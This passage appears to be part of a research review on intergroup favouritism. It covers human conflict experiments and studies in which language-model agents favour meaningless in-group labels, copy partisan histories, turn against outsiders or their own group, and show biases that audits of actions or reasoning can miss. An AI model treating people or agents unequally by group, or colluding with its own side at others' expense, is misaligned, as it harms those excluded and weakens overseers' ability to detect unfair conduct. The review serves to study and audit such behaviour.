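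Players still paid a lot into the conflict. When they could send short messages to their own group, they paid in an average of 89 per cent of their money, 31 per cent more than without messages. At that rate, each player ends with about 5.6 units instead of 10. Mäs and Dijkstra found no evidence that people paid to avoid the guilt of letting their group down. An exploratory analysis suggested that players were responding to encouragement and thanks. AI agents on the same team can usually message each other too, but these results come only from people.

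In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025), Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues measured people's preferences before they played. Their model uses the same kind of weights as the twelve-agent example. Participants first divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, then between a member of their own group and an outsider, keeping none. In one study, the participants were 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, two German football clubs with a fierce rivalry.

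Fans who were more generous to their fellow fans paid more into the conflict, as did those who more strongly favoured their fellow fans over rival fans. Each preference independently helped predict payments, but together with age and gender they explained only 12 per cent of the variation. Generosity towards one's own side can therefore contribute to a conflict even without a stronger bias against the other side.

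### When people can help without harming

In the ordinary game, a player can help their own group only by hurting the other group. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) added a second pool that helps the player's own group just as much without harming the other. According to Mäs and Dijkstra, contributors hardly ever chose the harmful pool. When groups of three played repeatedly, the harmless option significantly reduced conflict between them.

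An agent that put no weight on outsiders would have no reason to prefer either pool. The players' strong preference for the harmless one suggests that they gave outsiders at least a little weight, or followed a rule against needless harm. A little weight is enough in this game because sparing the other group takes nothing from one's own. In the twelve-agent example, sparing an outsider means forgoing a 3-point gain for a teammate, so an agent does it only if the weight it gives outsiders is above 0.4. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what people do when their group would have to give something up.

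The answer also depends on whether withholding help counts as harm. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the two-pool game with football fans and supporters of political parties. According to *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, their results show that the balance between loyalty to insiders and hostility to outsiders depends on how people can express that hostility. That paper also found that people who could help the other group became less inclined to harm it.

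### Groups compete harder than individuals

Two groups usually compete harder in a prisoner's dilemma than two individuals do, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that the effect was larger when group members decided together instead of separately, when players could communicate freely and when their interests conflicted severely. The effect was smaller when the experimenters had set the opponent to reciprocate.

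In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, Wildschut and Insko (2025) tested the effect on 398 students. They told some students that they would play one round against another student, and others that they belonged to a group of about ten whose majority vote would decide its move. Every student chose alone, without discussion. In the group condition, 74 per cent made the competitive choice, compared with 63 per cent of those playing as individuals. When both sides had equal power over the outcome, the figures were 69 and 43 per cent. The gap looked smaller when power was unequal, but the reduction could easily be due to chance.

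Researchers usually attribute the effect to fear and greed. People expect worse behaviour from a group than from an individual, and being in a group makes it easier to justify taking more. The students in groups trusted the other side less, but a wish to earn more than the other side best matched their choices. The same wish drove Tajfel's schoolboys. The students rated their reasons after choosing, so the ratings cannot prove what caused the choices.

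Pressure from one's own group also contributes to losses between groups. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) describes an experiment in which 236 students sat in cubicles, three on each side of a room. Each student talked by video for a minute with the person opposite, then played one prisoner's dilemma against that person. In the group condition, the three students on each side expected to share their winnings equally. Some students also expected to meet the others on their side afterwards to discuss what they had done.

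| Share of competitive choices | Playing as individuals | Playing as group members |
|---|---|---|
| Choice stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Student expects to discuss it with her side | 14% | 50% |

The gap between groups and individuals was statistically significant only when students expected to discuss their choices. About half of the group members thought their side wanted them to compete, whether or not they expected a discussion, but they were much more likely to compete if they would have to answer for their choice. If AI agents respond the same way, holding them accountable to their own team could make them treat outsiders worse.

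### Does caring more make it worse?

Wildschut and Insko cite earlier research showing that guilt-prone people compete less than others when they play as individuals, but compete more on behalf of a group if something reminds them of its members' interests. The twelve-agent example predicts this pattern for someone who puts a high weight on insiders and a low one on outsiders.

However, people who care more about others often care about outsiders too. Among the football fans, those who were more generous to their own side tended to favour it less over the other side. Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, found a similar pattern among 4,846 people randomly assigned to a yellow or a purple team.

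Participants voted for one of two team colours in groups of 18 to 24. They had four minutes to change their votes and could see a poll of some of the others. If a colour won the required majority, 60 or 70 per cent depending on the session, each member of its team received $2 and each member of the other team received between $0.50 and $1. Otherwise, nobody received anything. Only 47 per cent of sessions reached the required majority, so nobody was paid in the rest.

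A selfish player who is sure that her team cannot win should vote for the other colour, because a small payment is better than none. A player who keeps voting for her own colour may be loyal, but she may also be selfishly gambling on the $2. After the vote, participants could share some money with a stranger who had not taken part. Those who gave more had been more willing to vote for the other team when it was ahead, and they identified less with their own team relative to the other. These relationships were weak, with standardised coefficients below 0.1, but they suggest that making an agent more generous need not make it favour its own group more.

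### Competing with insiders

The discontinuity experiments compare groups with individuals, so they don't show whether a person competes harder with outsiders than with insiders. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) tested this on 12,863 people in 51 countries. In its game, an attacker and a defender each have 10 units and secretly decide how many to spend on the contest. Both lose whatever they spend. An attacker who spends more than the defender takes everything the defender has left. For example, if the attacker spends 4 units and the defender spends 3, the attacker ends with 13, the defender ends with nothing, and the contest has destroyed 7 of the original 20.

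Each participant played both roles against one person from the same country, 25 people from other countries and one person of unknown nationality. People spent more against their compatriots, by 0.24 standard deviations in attack and 0.20 in defence, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. The difference was in the same direction in every country. Zoologists had found similar behaviour in other species and named it the nasty neighbour effect.

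Later results were mostly similar. A representative sample of 401 people in the United Kingdom also spent more against compatriots, both when attacking and when defending. In Kenya, 552 people from four ethnic communities spent more on defence against members of their own community, but the difference in spending on attack could have been due to chance. A history of violence between two communities made no difference.

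Romano and colleagues had 300 people in the United Kingdom play both the contest and a trust game. On average, participants trusted compatriots with more money and returned more to them, but also spent more on attacking them. How much a person cooperated in the trust game barely predicted how hard they competed in the contest.

Scarcity and status may explain the difference. In the British studies, people who felt they competed with compatriots for resources showed a stronger nasty neighbour effect. The last experiment used arbitrary groups of four, whose members could pay to reduce other people's earnings. When the target had earned less than they had, participants punished insiders more harshly than outsiders. When the target had earned more, they punished outsiders more harshly. Romano and colleagues suggest that people attack poorer insiders to protect their own rank within the group.

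These results don't fit a model in which people always put more weight on insiders, since such people would attack their own group least. Either the weights change with the situation or other motives, such as rank, can override them. But attackers in this contest keep the winnings, whereas in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma the whole group benefits. Loyalty gives an agent a reason to harm an outsider only when the harm helps an insider. The contest is evidence against the idea that people are generally more hostile to outsiders, but it does not rule out the losses in the twelve-agent example.

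Romano and colleagues also caution against applying their findings to friends, families or small communities, because most of the groups they studied were large and anonymous. Neither pattern appeared when people could choose whether to compete against a political ally or an opponent.

### Cooperation that leaves others out

Agents that get better at cooperating may also do more harm to those they exclude, as Dafoe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. For example, cryptocurrencies and reputation systems help criminals work together, bidders in an auction can collude over prices, and a more united country can be a greater danger to its rivals.

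Agents can also use the same skills to coerce each other. An agent that understands what another wants may learn its weaknesses, and an agent that can make believable promises can make its threats believable too.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while harm to others is a side effect and will often be smaller. They also expect improvements in coercion to largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. They add that, historically, larger cooperative units, from tribes to cities to states, seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

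The twelve-agent example shows where the first two arguments can fail. The actor's group gains a net 2 points from the harmful act while an outsider loses 5, so the side effect is larger than the benefit. When both groups perform the act, their losses add up. Dafoe and colleagues accept that their argument about coercion works best when coercion only transfers wealth, although they think that deterrence often restrains more destructive abilities. Much therefore depends on how widely agents cooperate, because if all twelve belong to one group, there is no outsider to take from.

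Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that strong competition between groups may be a good way to teach agents to cooperate, but they warn that it may be hard to do this without also teaching coercion. In Tonini and Galke's tournament, teammates who cooperated took no points from anyone else, because each move changed the scores of only the two agents playing. Where teammates can gain by taking from a third agent, closer cooperation between them could leave the whole population worse off.

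## Do language-model agents favour a group with a meaningless label?

The groups in the examples above lose points because their members give more weight to insiders than to outsiders. Early evidence that language models might do the same came from *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", then compared the tone of the two sets.

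They collected 2,000 sentences from each model and classified each one as positive, neutral or negative. If a model's "We are" sentences were more often positive, they counted it as favouring the in-group. If its "They are" sentences were more often negative, they counted it as hostile to the out-group. The 2023 preprint of *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* covered 56 models, of which 52 showed the first pattern and 50 the second. In the final set of 77, nearly all base models were biased. (A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions.)

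Real conversations between people and chatbots contained the same patterns. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*, reports that the odds of being positive were 80 per cent higher for the models' "We are" sentences than for their "They are" sentences. If half of the "They are" sentences were positive, for example, about 64 per cent of the "We are" sentences would be. The odds of being negative were 57 per cent higher for the "They are" sentences. In sentences that the human users wrote, the corresponding differences were 86 per cent for positive sentences and 158 per cent for negative ones.

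Biased text does not show how an agent will act, and an agent that is polite to everyone can still help outsiders less. A model completing "We are" belongs to no group and gives nothing to anyone. People often write "We are" about a company or club they are proud of, so a model that predicts text well will reproduce their pride whether or not it would treat anyone differently. Measures of text can also disagree with each other. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions often narrowed the gap in sentiment between the two kinds of sentence, while gaps in toxicity were more persistent.

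### Twenty agents and two labels

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, tested what agents do to one another. Each simulation had twenty agents running on the same model, ten with the invented label Kappa and ten with the label Tilon. Every agent also had a short personality description and a summary of its past interactions. On each turn, the simulation paired one agent with a random partner, and the agent chose one of six actions. These changed the agents' trust in each other, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1:

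| Action | Actor's trust in partner | Partner's trust in actor |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Compliment | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Offer an alliance | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Stay neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip about a third agent | −0.05 | 0 |
| Criticise | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Gossip also lowered the partner's trust in the third agent by 0.05, and an alliance offer succeeded only if the partner's trust was above 0.55.

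Lee compared three conditions. Agents could not see their partners' labels in the first but could in the second. The third kept the labels visible and added scarcity by letting each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The simulation replaced any action over this limit with a neutral one. Lee ran each condition 20 times with different random seeds, for 500 turns a run, on models from six families. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

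The main result is the trust gap, which is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group. The last two columns give the largest difference, in percentage points, between how often agents chose any one action with insiders and how often they chose it with outsiders.

| Model | Trust gap, labels hidden | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, visible with budget | Largest action difference, visible | Largest action difference, with budget |
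|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 30.1 | 16.3 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

The trust gap was close to zero when labels were hidden and ranged from 0.014 to 0.100 when they were visible. Each label went to half the agents, so a model that merely preferred the name Kappa would have produced no gap on average.

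Lee reports a difference in actions of 5 to 16 percentage points in the abstract but 6 to 30 in the results, and doesn't explain why the ranges differ. The table suggests that they come from different runs. The range of 6 to 30 matches the runs with visible labels and no budget, from OLMo to Qwen3. The range of 5 to 16 matches the runs with the budget, but only if OLMo is left out, because its largest difference in those runs was half a percentage point. The abstract's claim of a significant difference in all six models therefore fits the runs without the budget better.

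Two consecutive turns from a Qwen3 run illustrate the bias. An agent labelled Kappa had a trust score of 0.50 towards both of its partners, but it greeted the first, a Tilon, neutrally and complimented the second, a Kappa, on its "willingness to engage in constructive dialogue". Qwen3 explained one neutral action towards an outsider with the words "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction", although its instructions did not mention a rivalry.

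The agents saw labels up to 21 times per turn, because their list of trust scores included everyone's group. When Lee cut this to two, the agent's own label and its partner's, the models still showed between 34 and 80 per cent of the effect. Repetition therefore strengthens the bias but isn't needed to produce it.

With Falcon, the labels made agents less friendly to outsiders without making them friendlier to insiders. Average trust was about 0.671 with labels hidden. With labels visible, it was 0.670 towards insiders and 0.624 towards outsiders. Balliet and colleagues found the reverse in people, who favoured insiders mainly by being more generous to them. Falcon agents rarely did anything hostile, but they mostly stayed neutral towards outsiders when they might have been friendly.

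### Counting actions without their recipients

The bias lay in who received each action, so counting how often the agents criticised, gossiped or complimented would miss it. Visible labels did not make any model criticise or gossip more. When labels became visible, no action's share changed by more than 0.6 percentage points in the Llama runs or 1.3 in the Gemma runs. The other four models changed more, by 3.4 to 9.8 points. Qwen3, for example, replaced some compliments with cooperation, but a change in the totals cannot show which group gained or lost.

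In the Gemma runs with the budget, agents complimented 76 per cent of the insiders they met and 65 per cent of the outsiders, and were neutral to nearly all the rest. The totals over 10,000 turns, 70 per cent compliments and 30 per cent neutral actions, do not show this gap, because agents that complimented 70 per cent of each group would produce the same totals.

The agents did nothing to hide this discrimination, although Lee calls it covert. The logs recorded every recipient, so an auditor could find the bias by tabulating each action separately for insiders and outsiders. This is harder outside an experiment, where an agent might respond to a colleague's model family, owner or team, and the auditor has to know which of these to compare. Unequal treatment may also have a good reason, such as when an agent sends most of its coding questions to the coding team. In the experiment, the labels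 Kappa and Tilon meant nothing, so any difference in treatment was unwarranted.

Lee repeated the experiment and recorded the agents' written reasoning, which is another place to look for bias. Agents mentioned a group label in 7 to 31 per cent of turns when labels were visible, and in about 1 per cent or less when they were hidden. An auditor reading the reasoning would have reason to suspect that labels mattered, but would find no sign of it in most turns.

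Lee also recommends checking whether members of different groups end up with different amounts of trust, work or resources. This can reveal many small differences that accumulate, but the result depends on how the system combines them.

### How much of the gap did the simulation create?

The trust gap comes from both the models' choices and the rules Lee built into the simulation. Every compliment automatically raises both agents' trust by 0.15, so the recipient doesn't choose whether to return the goodwill. The agents also see their trust scores before choosing, so one friendly act can lead to another.

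The final trust gap is no stronger evidence of bias than the agents' choices, because the rules turn those choices into trust. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair meets about 2.6 times in 500 turns. With labels visible, Llama agents complimented insiders 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders. At 0.15 per compliment, this adds about 0.018 to the trust gap per meeting, or 0.047 over 2.6 meetings. The observed gap was smaller, at 0.033, perhaps because trust cannot rise above 1. Lee reports the average difference in trust gained per turn for each model. Multiplying it by 2.6 gives more than the observed gap in all six cases.

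Lee's own estimate of the accumulation is much higher. In simulations without a language model, each percentage point of difference in compliments added about 0.012 to the trust gap. That rate predicts a gap of 0.143 for Llama, more than four times the actual one. Lee reports a closer prediction of 0.064, but it pairs the 5.3-point difference from runs that had a budget with the trust gap from runs that didn't.

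Feedback from the trust scores may also have increased the differences in the agents' choices, since insiders had slightly higher scores as a run went on. It is unlikely to explain most of the differences, because average trust in the two groups differed by no more than 0.10 even at the end, and the same feedback produced no gap when labels were hidden. Comparing only turns on which the partners had equal trust scores, as in the Qwen3 example, would better isolate the label's effect.

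Lee found that the gap was still growing after 500 turns and expects longer deployments to widen it further. But in this simulation the gap should eventually close, because the agents almost never do anything that lowers trust, so nearly all scores would reach 1 given enough turns. Lee assigned partners at random. In a real system, agents that can choose their partners might keep giving work to insiders and never learn that outsiders are just as good.

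Lee's standardised effects, which range from 0.84 to 4.52, measure the gap relative to how much it varied between runs. They are therefore better evidence that the bias was consistent than that it was large, even though they would count as large by the usual benchmarks in psychology.

### Why scarcity did not increase the bias

Realistic conflict theory predicts that scarcity makes groups more hostile to each other. In Lee's simulation, every model's average trust gap was smaller with the budget, and Lee found no significant increase for any model.

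However, the budget did not make the groups compete, because each agent had its own allowance and spending it on an insider took nothing from the other group. Lee's result is therefore weak evidence against the theory.

The budget also limited agents' chances to show favouritism. Without it, OLMo agents cooperated on 68 per cent of turns, and more often with insiders. With it, they cooperated on about 23 per cent, almost equally with both groups. When an agent tried to cooperate with an insider after using up its budget, the simulation recorded a neutral action, so the attempted favouritism did not appear in the results.

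Llama and Mistral rarely used the rationed actions, but their behaviour also changed. Compliments rose from about 85 to 93 per cent of Llama's actions and from about 73 to 89 per cent of Mistral's. Because both models complimented nearly everyone, they had little room to treat insiders better. Falcon came closest to the theory's prediction. The difference between how often it offered alliances to insiders and to outsiders grew from 3.8 to 8.7 percentage points, although its overall trust gap hardly changed.

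Lee also tested whether the agents were only following an implied instruction to favour their group. Lee told them that their groups might be competing and that sticking together could bring an advantage, which should have strengthened the effect if that explanation were right. The standardised effect was weaker for four of the six models, so Lee rejects the explanation. But three of those four, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, now complimented their partners on 98 or 99 per cent of turns, which again left few chances to discriminate. Qwen3, which had hardly gossiped under the neutral instructions, now gossiped 7.4 percentage points more often when its partner was an outsider.

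### Dividing points and trusting answers

Lee's second paper, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), tests agents on an allocation like those Tajfel gave the schoolboys. It sorts them into arbitrary groups, has each make a single allocation and reports a bias similar to that of people. The agents give up nothing in this task, which Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found inflates the effect of a label. (Other researchers use the task to compare how agents treat AI systems and people, as in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026).)

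Agents in a minority may favour their group more than those in a majority. Chen split GPT-4.1 mini agents into groups of three and nine and had them divide points over ten rounds. Over those rounds, favouritism rose by 5.8 points out of 10 in the minority and 4.3 in the majority. Chen describes this result as consistent with Lee's second paper.

Some models sometimes refuse to divide points by group. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on this task. Without a persona, the model refused in 10 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the experiment. With an agreeable or disagreeable persona, it refused in less than 5 per cent. An average that leaves out refusals covers only the cases in which the model divided the points. The model also showed less favouritism in a counterfactual version of the experiment than in the classic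 one, so some of its behaviour may come from recognising a famous study.

Arbitrary labels also affect whose answers a model accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), twelve models worked on nine tasks as members of Group Blue or Group Green. When most members of their own group gave a wrong answer, the models adopted it about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent when the majority came from the other group. Swapping the colours made no difference. Having the models write out their reasoning first narrowed the gap to about 7 per cent versus 4 per cent.

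The evidence on model size is mixed. According to Chen, Leng and Yuan's *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (2024) found that label effects grow with a model's capacity. Lee's first paper cannot test this, because its six models are close in size and differ in design and training. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* reports that newer and larger models treat invented groups less equally when assigning tasks. But those models did not belong to any of the groups, so loyalty cannot be the reason.

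Chen's results show no simple trend across models. When agents divided 10 points they could not keep, the label alone led GPT-4.1 nano to give insiders 1.6 points more than outsiders. The difference was 6.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 4.9 for the full GPT-4.1 and 9.6 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both groups the same number of points.

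## Is the favouritism caused by the label, by shared history or by copying others?

Agents that can see group labels also build a history with one another, so a bias that appears after many rounds could come from the label, from what other agents have done, or from both. Chen simulated about 4,400 small societies with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models to separate these causes.

### The cue effect and the history effect

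A standard society had eight agents in two groups of four, with arbitrary group names such as Blue and Gold. The agents identified each other only by handles, A1 to A8. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent had a log showing what it had given and received, and which group everyone was in.

Chen then had each agent make a series of separate choices between an insider and an outsider, with no memory of its earlier choices in the series. The conditions came in pairs, and the two conditions in each pair differed in only one respect. For example, an agent might see the same two candidates with and without their labels, or with and without the log.

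Favouritism here means the points an agent gives the insider minus the points it gives the outsider. Chen defines two effects as differences in favouritism:

- The cue effect is favouritism with labels but no history, minus favouritism with neither.
- The history effect is favouritism with both labels and history, minus favouritism with labels alone.

In one version of the task, agents had to give away all 10 points, as in earlier studies of language models. In the other, they could keep points for themselves. GPT-4.1 mini produced these results:

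| | Agent must give all points away | Agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|
| Cue effect | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| History effect | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Both together | 6.65 | 5.61 |

The total is similar in the two versions, but the label's share of it falls from 94 to 33 per cent.

If the agent shows no favouritism without labels, a cue effect of 6.23 means it splits the points about 8 to 2. That leaves little room for shared history to increase the favouritism. Chen changed the prompt one phrase at a time to find out why the label had such a large effect. When Chen deleted the statement that the agent would receive nothing either way, all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half of choices to a quarter. Letting the agent keep points eliminated them. Chen concludes that the model is prone to act out its group membership when its choice doesn't affect what it receives.

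Part of the drop, though, occurred because GPT-4.1 mini gave away fewer points when it had no history. It kept about 4 points, which left only about 6 to divide, so its favouritism could not exceed about 6. As a share of the points it gave away, its cue effect fell by half, from about 62 per cent to about 31 per cent, compared with a 70 per cent drop in the raw figures.

History also made agents more generous. On every OpenAI model except GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-6 Astra, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history and between 0 and 2.8 with one. If GPT-4.1 mini had given away all 10 points in the same proportions as it did without a history, its favouritism would have risen from 1.84 to about 3.1. It actually rose to 5.6, so larger gifts can explain at most about a third of the history effect.

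The pattern holds for most of the other models. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a large cue effect in the free version, the median cue effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points. With that option, the history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points on eleven of the fifteen models. The history effect also grew with the number of rounds. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra were close to their maximum after two rounds, while GPT-4.1 and o3 were still becoming more partial after ten.

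Favouritism also extended to strangers. Chen added two newcomers, one with each label, who had not dealt with anyone. GPT-4.1 mini favoured the newcomer from its own group by 3.49 points more when it had a history than when it had none.

### How reliable are the numbers?

The GPT-4.1 mini result depends on the format of the prompt. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of shared history fell from 3.77 points to −0.10 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 for GPT-4o. On nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those models.

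The study used 3.3 million model calls, but agents in one society share a history, so Chen counts each society as a single observation. Each condition has only four to eight societies per model. That is enough to detect an effect as large as 3.77 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.95 to 4.59), but it is less useful for comparing models whose effects differ by a point.

The label also helps to create the history. Agents could see everyone's group during the ten rounds, so any initial preference for their own group entered the logs, and later choices could build on it. In the experiments after the main comparison of models, Chen ran these rounds with the free version of the task, where labels have their largest effect. Withholding the log shows how much an agent's choice depends on past events, but not what those events would have been if nobody had seen a label.

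### The alias test

Many agents still favoured insiders when Chen hid the labels after the ten rounds. An agent can remember that A7 belongs to the Blue group without seeing a label, so this result does not necessarily show a lasting bias.

Chen therefore gave the same two candidates new handles and left the agent's log unchanged. With the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 6.58 points to 0.11. With the labels visible, changing the handles made almost no difference on eleven of the fifteen models and a difference of at most 1.4 points on the other four.

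The test explains how agents identify insiders, but not why they favour them. Without a label or a familiar handle, even a very loyal agent could not tell which candidate was in its group. Lee found no trust gap when labels were hidden, which is also compatible with this result because those agents had never learned anyone's group.

### Scripted histories

To test why history matters, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. In one script, each group favoured its own members; in another, everyone split the points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. A further script contrasted individuals with their groups. Each group favoured itself, but the insider in the test had given the agent only 0 to 2 points each time, while the outsider had given it 8 to 10.

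The table shows favouritism after each script for some of the models. Chen hid the labels during these tests, but the agents could recognise the candidates by their handles.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
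| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the outsider after seeing their own group do so, and none favoured insiders by more than 1.6 points after seeing even splits. An agent with a strong, fixed preference for its own group should favour insiders whatever behaviour it has seen.

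A rough calculation shows that any fixed preference is small. If favouritism is the sum of a fixed preference and a response to the script, and the response is equally strong in either direction, then averaging the results of the two opposite scripts cancels the response and leaves the preference. That average is about 0.5 points for GPT-4.1 mini and almost exactly zero for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

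When the insider was stingy and the outsider generous, the models split by capability. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still gave more to the insider. Displaying the labels moved some models back towards their group. GPT-4.1's favouritism rose from −1.6 to 0.5 points and GPT-4o's from −1.3 to 1.4, so both now favoured the insider despite ten rounds of evidence about the two candidates.

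### Copying or repaying?

Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have watched their group do, but they may also be repaying those who treated them well. An agent's log contains only the allocations it made or received, so when it shows insiders favouring their own group, it also shows them being generous to that agent. An agent that only returned favours would favour insiders after such a history and turn against them if they had been stingy. Agents running on the stronger models did turn against the stingy insider.

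Two more scripts help to separate the explanations. One contained only the agent's own past allocations, and the other only what other agents had done. GPT-4.1 mini favoured insiders by 5.07 points after seeing only its own partisan choices. It had nothing to repay and nobody to copy, so it was probably being consistent with its past behaviour. It favoured insiders by 4.21 points after seeing only the others' choices, which could be either copying or repayment.

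The favouritism towards newcomers is harder to explain as repayment, because the newcomers had given the agent nothing. An agent might still expect newcomers to behave like others with the same label, which would fit Yamagishi's account of favouritism in people.

Chen's test of switching groups provides evidence on both sides. The societies had three groups of unequal wealth, and each agent received a free offer to move. Social identity theory predicts that members of a poor group will leave for a richer one if they can, but hardly any did. Across 2,304 offers, agents on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models never moved. Those in the poor group typically explained that members had "consistently reciprocated my support", which suggests repayment. (An invitation from the richest other group was more persuasive. It moved all the GPT-4o mini agents and 93 per cent of the GPT-4o agents, but at most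 3 per cent on six of the stronger models.)

Chen then used a script to move agents to a new group, regardless of what they had chosen, and had them divide points between two strangers, one with the old group's label and one with the new group's. Agents favoured the stranger with the new label on fourteen of the fifteen models. If they had been repaying their old group's kindness, they should have favoured the one with the old label. They seem to have learned a general rule that members look after their own group, and applied it to their new group. However, they had seen several scripted rounds after the move, so they may have been responding to how the new group behaved.

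### What kind of conformity is it?

Psychologists distinguish between going along with others because they may know something and doing so to be accepted. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues tested six models for both in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026). Each model had to vote on which fruit to display in a room. In the prompt, the researchers gave it a private preference, such as apple, and told it that other participants preferred banana.

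Four of the six models switched to the others' choice more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. A fifth model did so when the vote would also count in its performance review. Five models conformed more when the others had seen the room and so knew more about it. Dividing points, like choosing a fruit, has no correct answer. Running Chen's task with secret and public choices would therefore show whether agents treat their group's behaviour as guidance or as something the group expects of them.

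Bito and colleagues also found that influence can spread through an irrelevant label. They showed the models a record of past meetings in which others kept agreeing with a speaker in a green shirt. When a different speaker then gave an opinion, three of the six models agreed more often if the speaker wore green rather than yellow, one agreed less often, and two never agreed in either case. Chen's labels may work similarly, by connecting a stranger to the record of others with the same label.

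Chen calls the pattern that agents copy a "norm", but some researchers use that word more strictly. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a pattern as a norm only if members of the community keep it going by how they react to those who follow or break it. It must also be one of several patterns that similar communities could have settled on.

Scripted peers cannot react, so copying them does not meet this definition. Anagnou and Salge call such behaviour an "emulated regularity" because people once enforced conformity on one another, and a model trained on their writing reproduces the habit without the enforcement. Chen's live rounds come closer to meeting the definition, since agents can reward and punish each other with points. To show that favouritism is a norm there, an experimenter would have to remove that ability and see whether the favouritism disappeared.

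### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both looked fair in live play, but they responded very differently to a partisan script.

Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 live choices, but after a script in which each group favoured itself, Astra favoured insiders by 5.61 points. Chen explains that the agents in the live runs began with even splits, so their logs contained only even splits, and they kept splitting evenly.

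When Chen showed Astra only its own partisan choices, it favoured insiders by 0.23 points, compared with 4.96 when it saw only what others had done. Chen therefore calls Astra a pure conformist. Astra could also be repaying insiders who were generous to it, since the others' choices include everything it received. In either case, testing Astra agents only with each other is a poor guide to how they would behave among partisan agents.

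Astra becomes partisan when given a partisan history, but live Astra societies started with even splits and kept to them. This also shows why Anagnou and Salge require that different communities can arrive at different patterns. Under their definition, a pattern does not count as an alternative if a population never reaches it by itself, even if the population might keep it up once placed in it.

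Opus copied favouritism towards outsiders about four times as strongly as favouritism towards insiders. It favoured outsiders by 3.23 points after seeing its group do so, but favoured insiders by only 0.83 points after the partisan script. Chen suggests that Opus has a built-in reluctance to favour its own group. An audit that looked only for favouritism towards insiders would miss the bias Opus showed against its own group when it copied the others.

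### Betrayal and repair

Chen also tested what happens when an agent's own group turns against it. After ten real rounds, each agent saw five scripted rounds in which two members of its group targeted it and the rest of the group went along. The agent then rated how strongly it identified with each group, from 1 to 7. Chen subtracted the rating for the other group from the rating for the agent's own group, giving a score from −6 to 6.

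This score fell by 3 to 9 points on every OpenAI model. On twelve of the fifteen, agents also gave much less to other members of their group, including those who had not targeted them. They did not transfer their support to the other side, and on most models they kept 8 or 9 of the 10 points for themselves.

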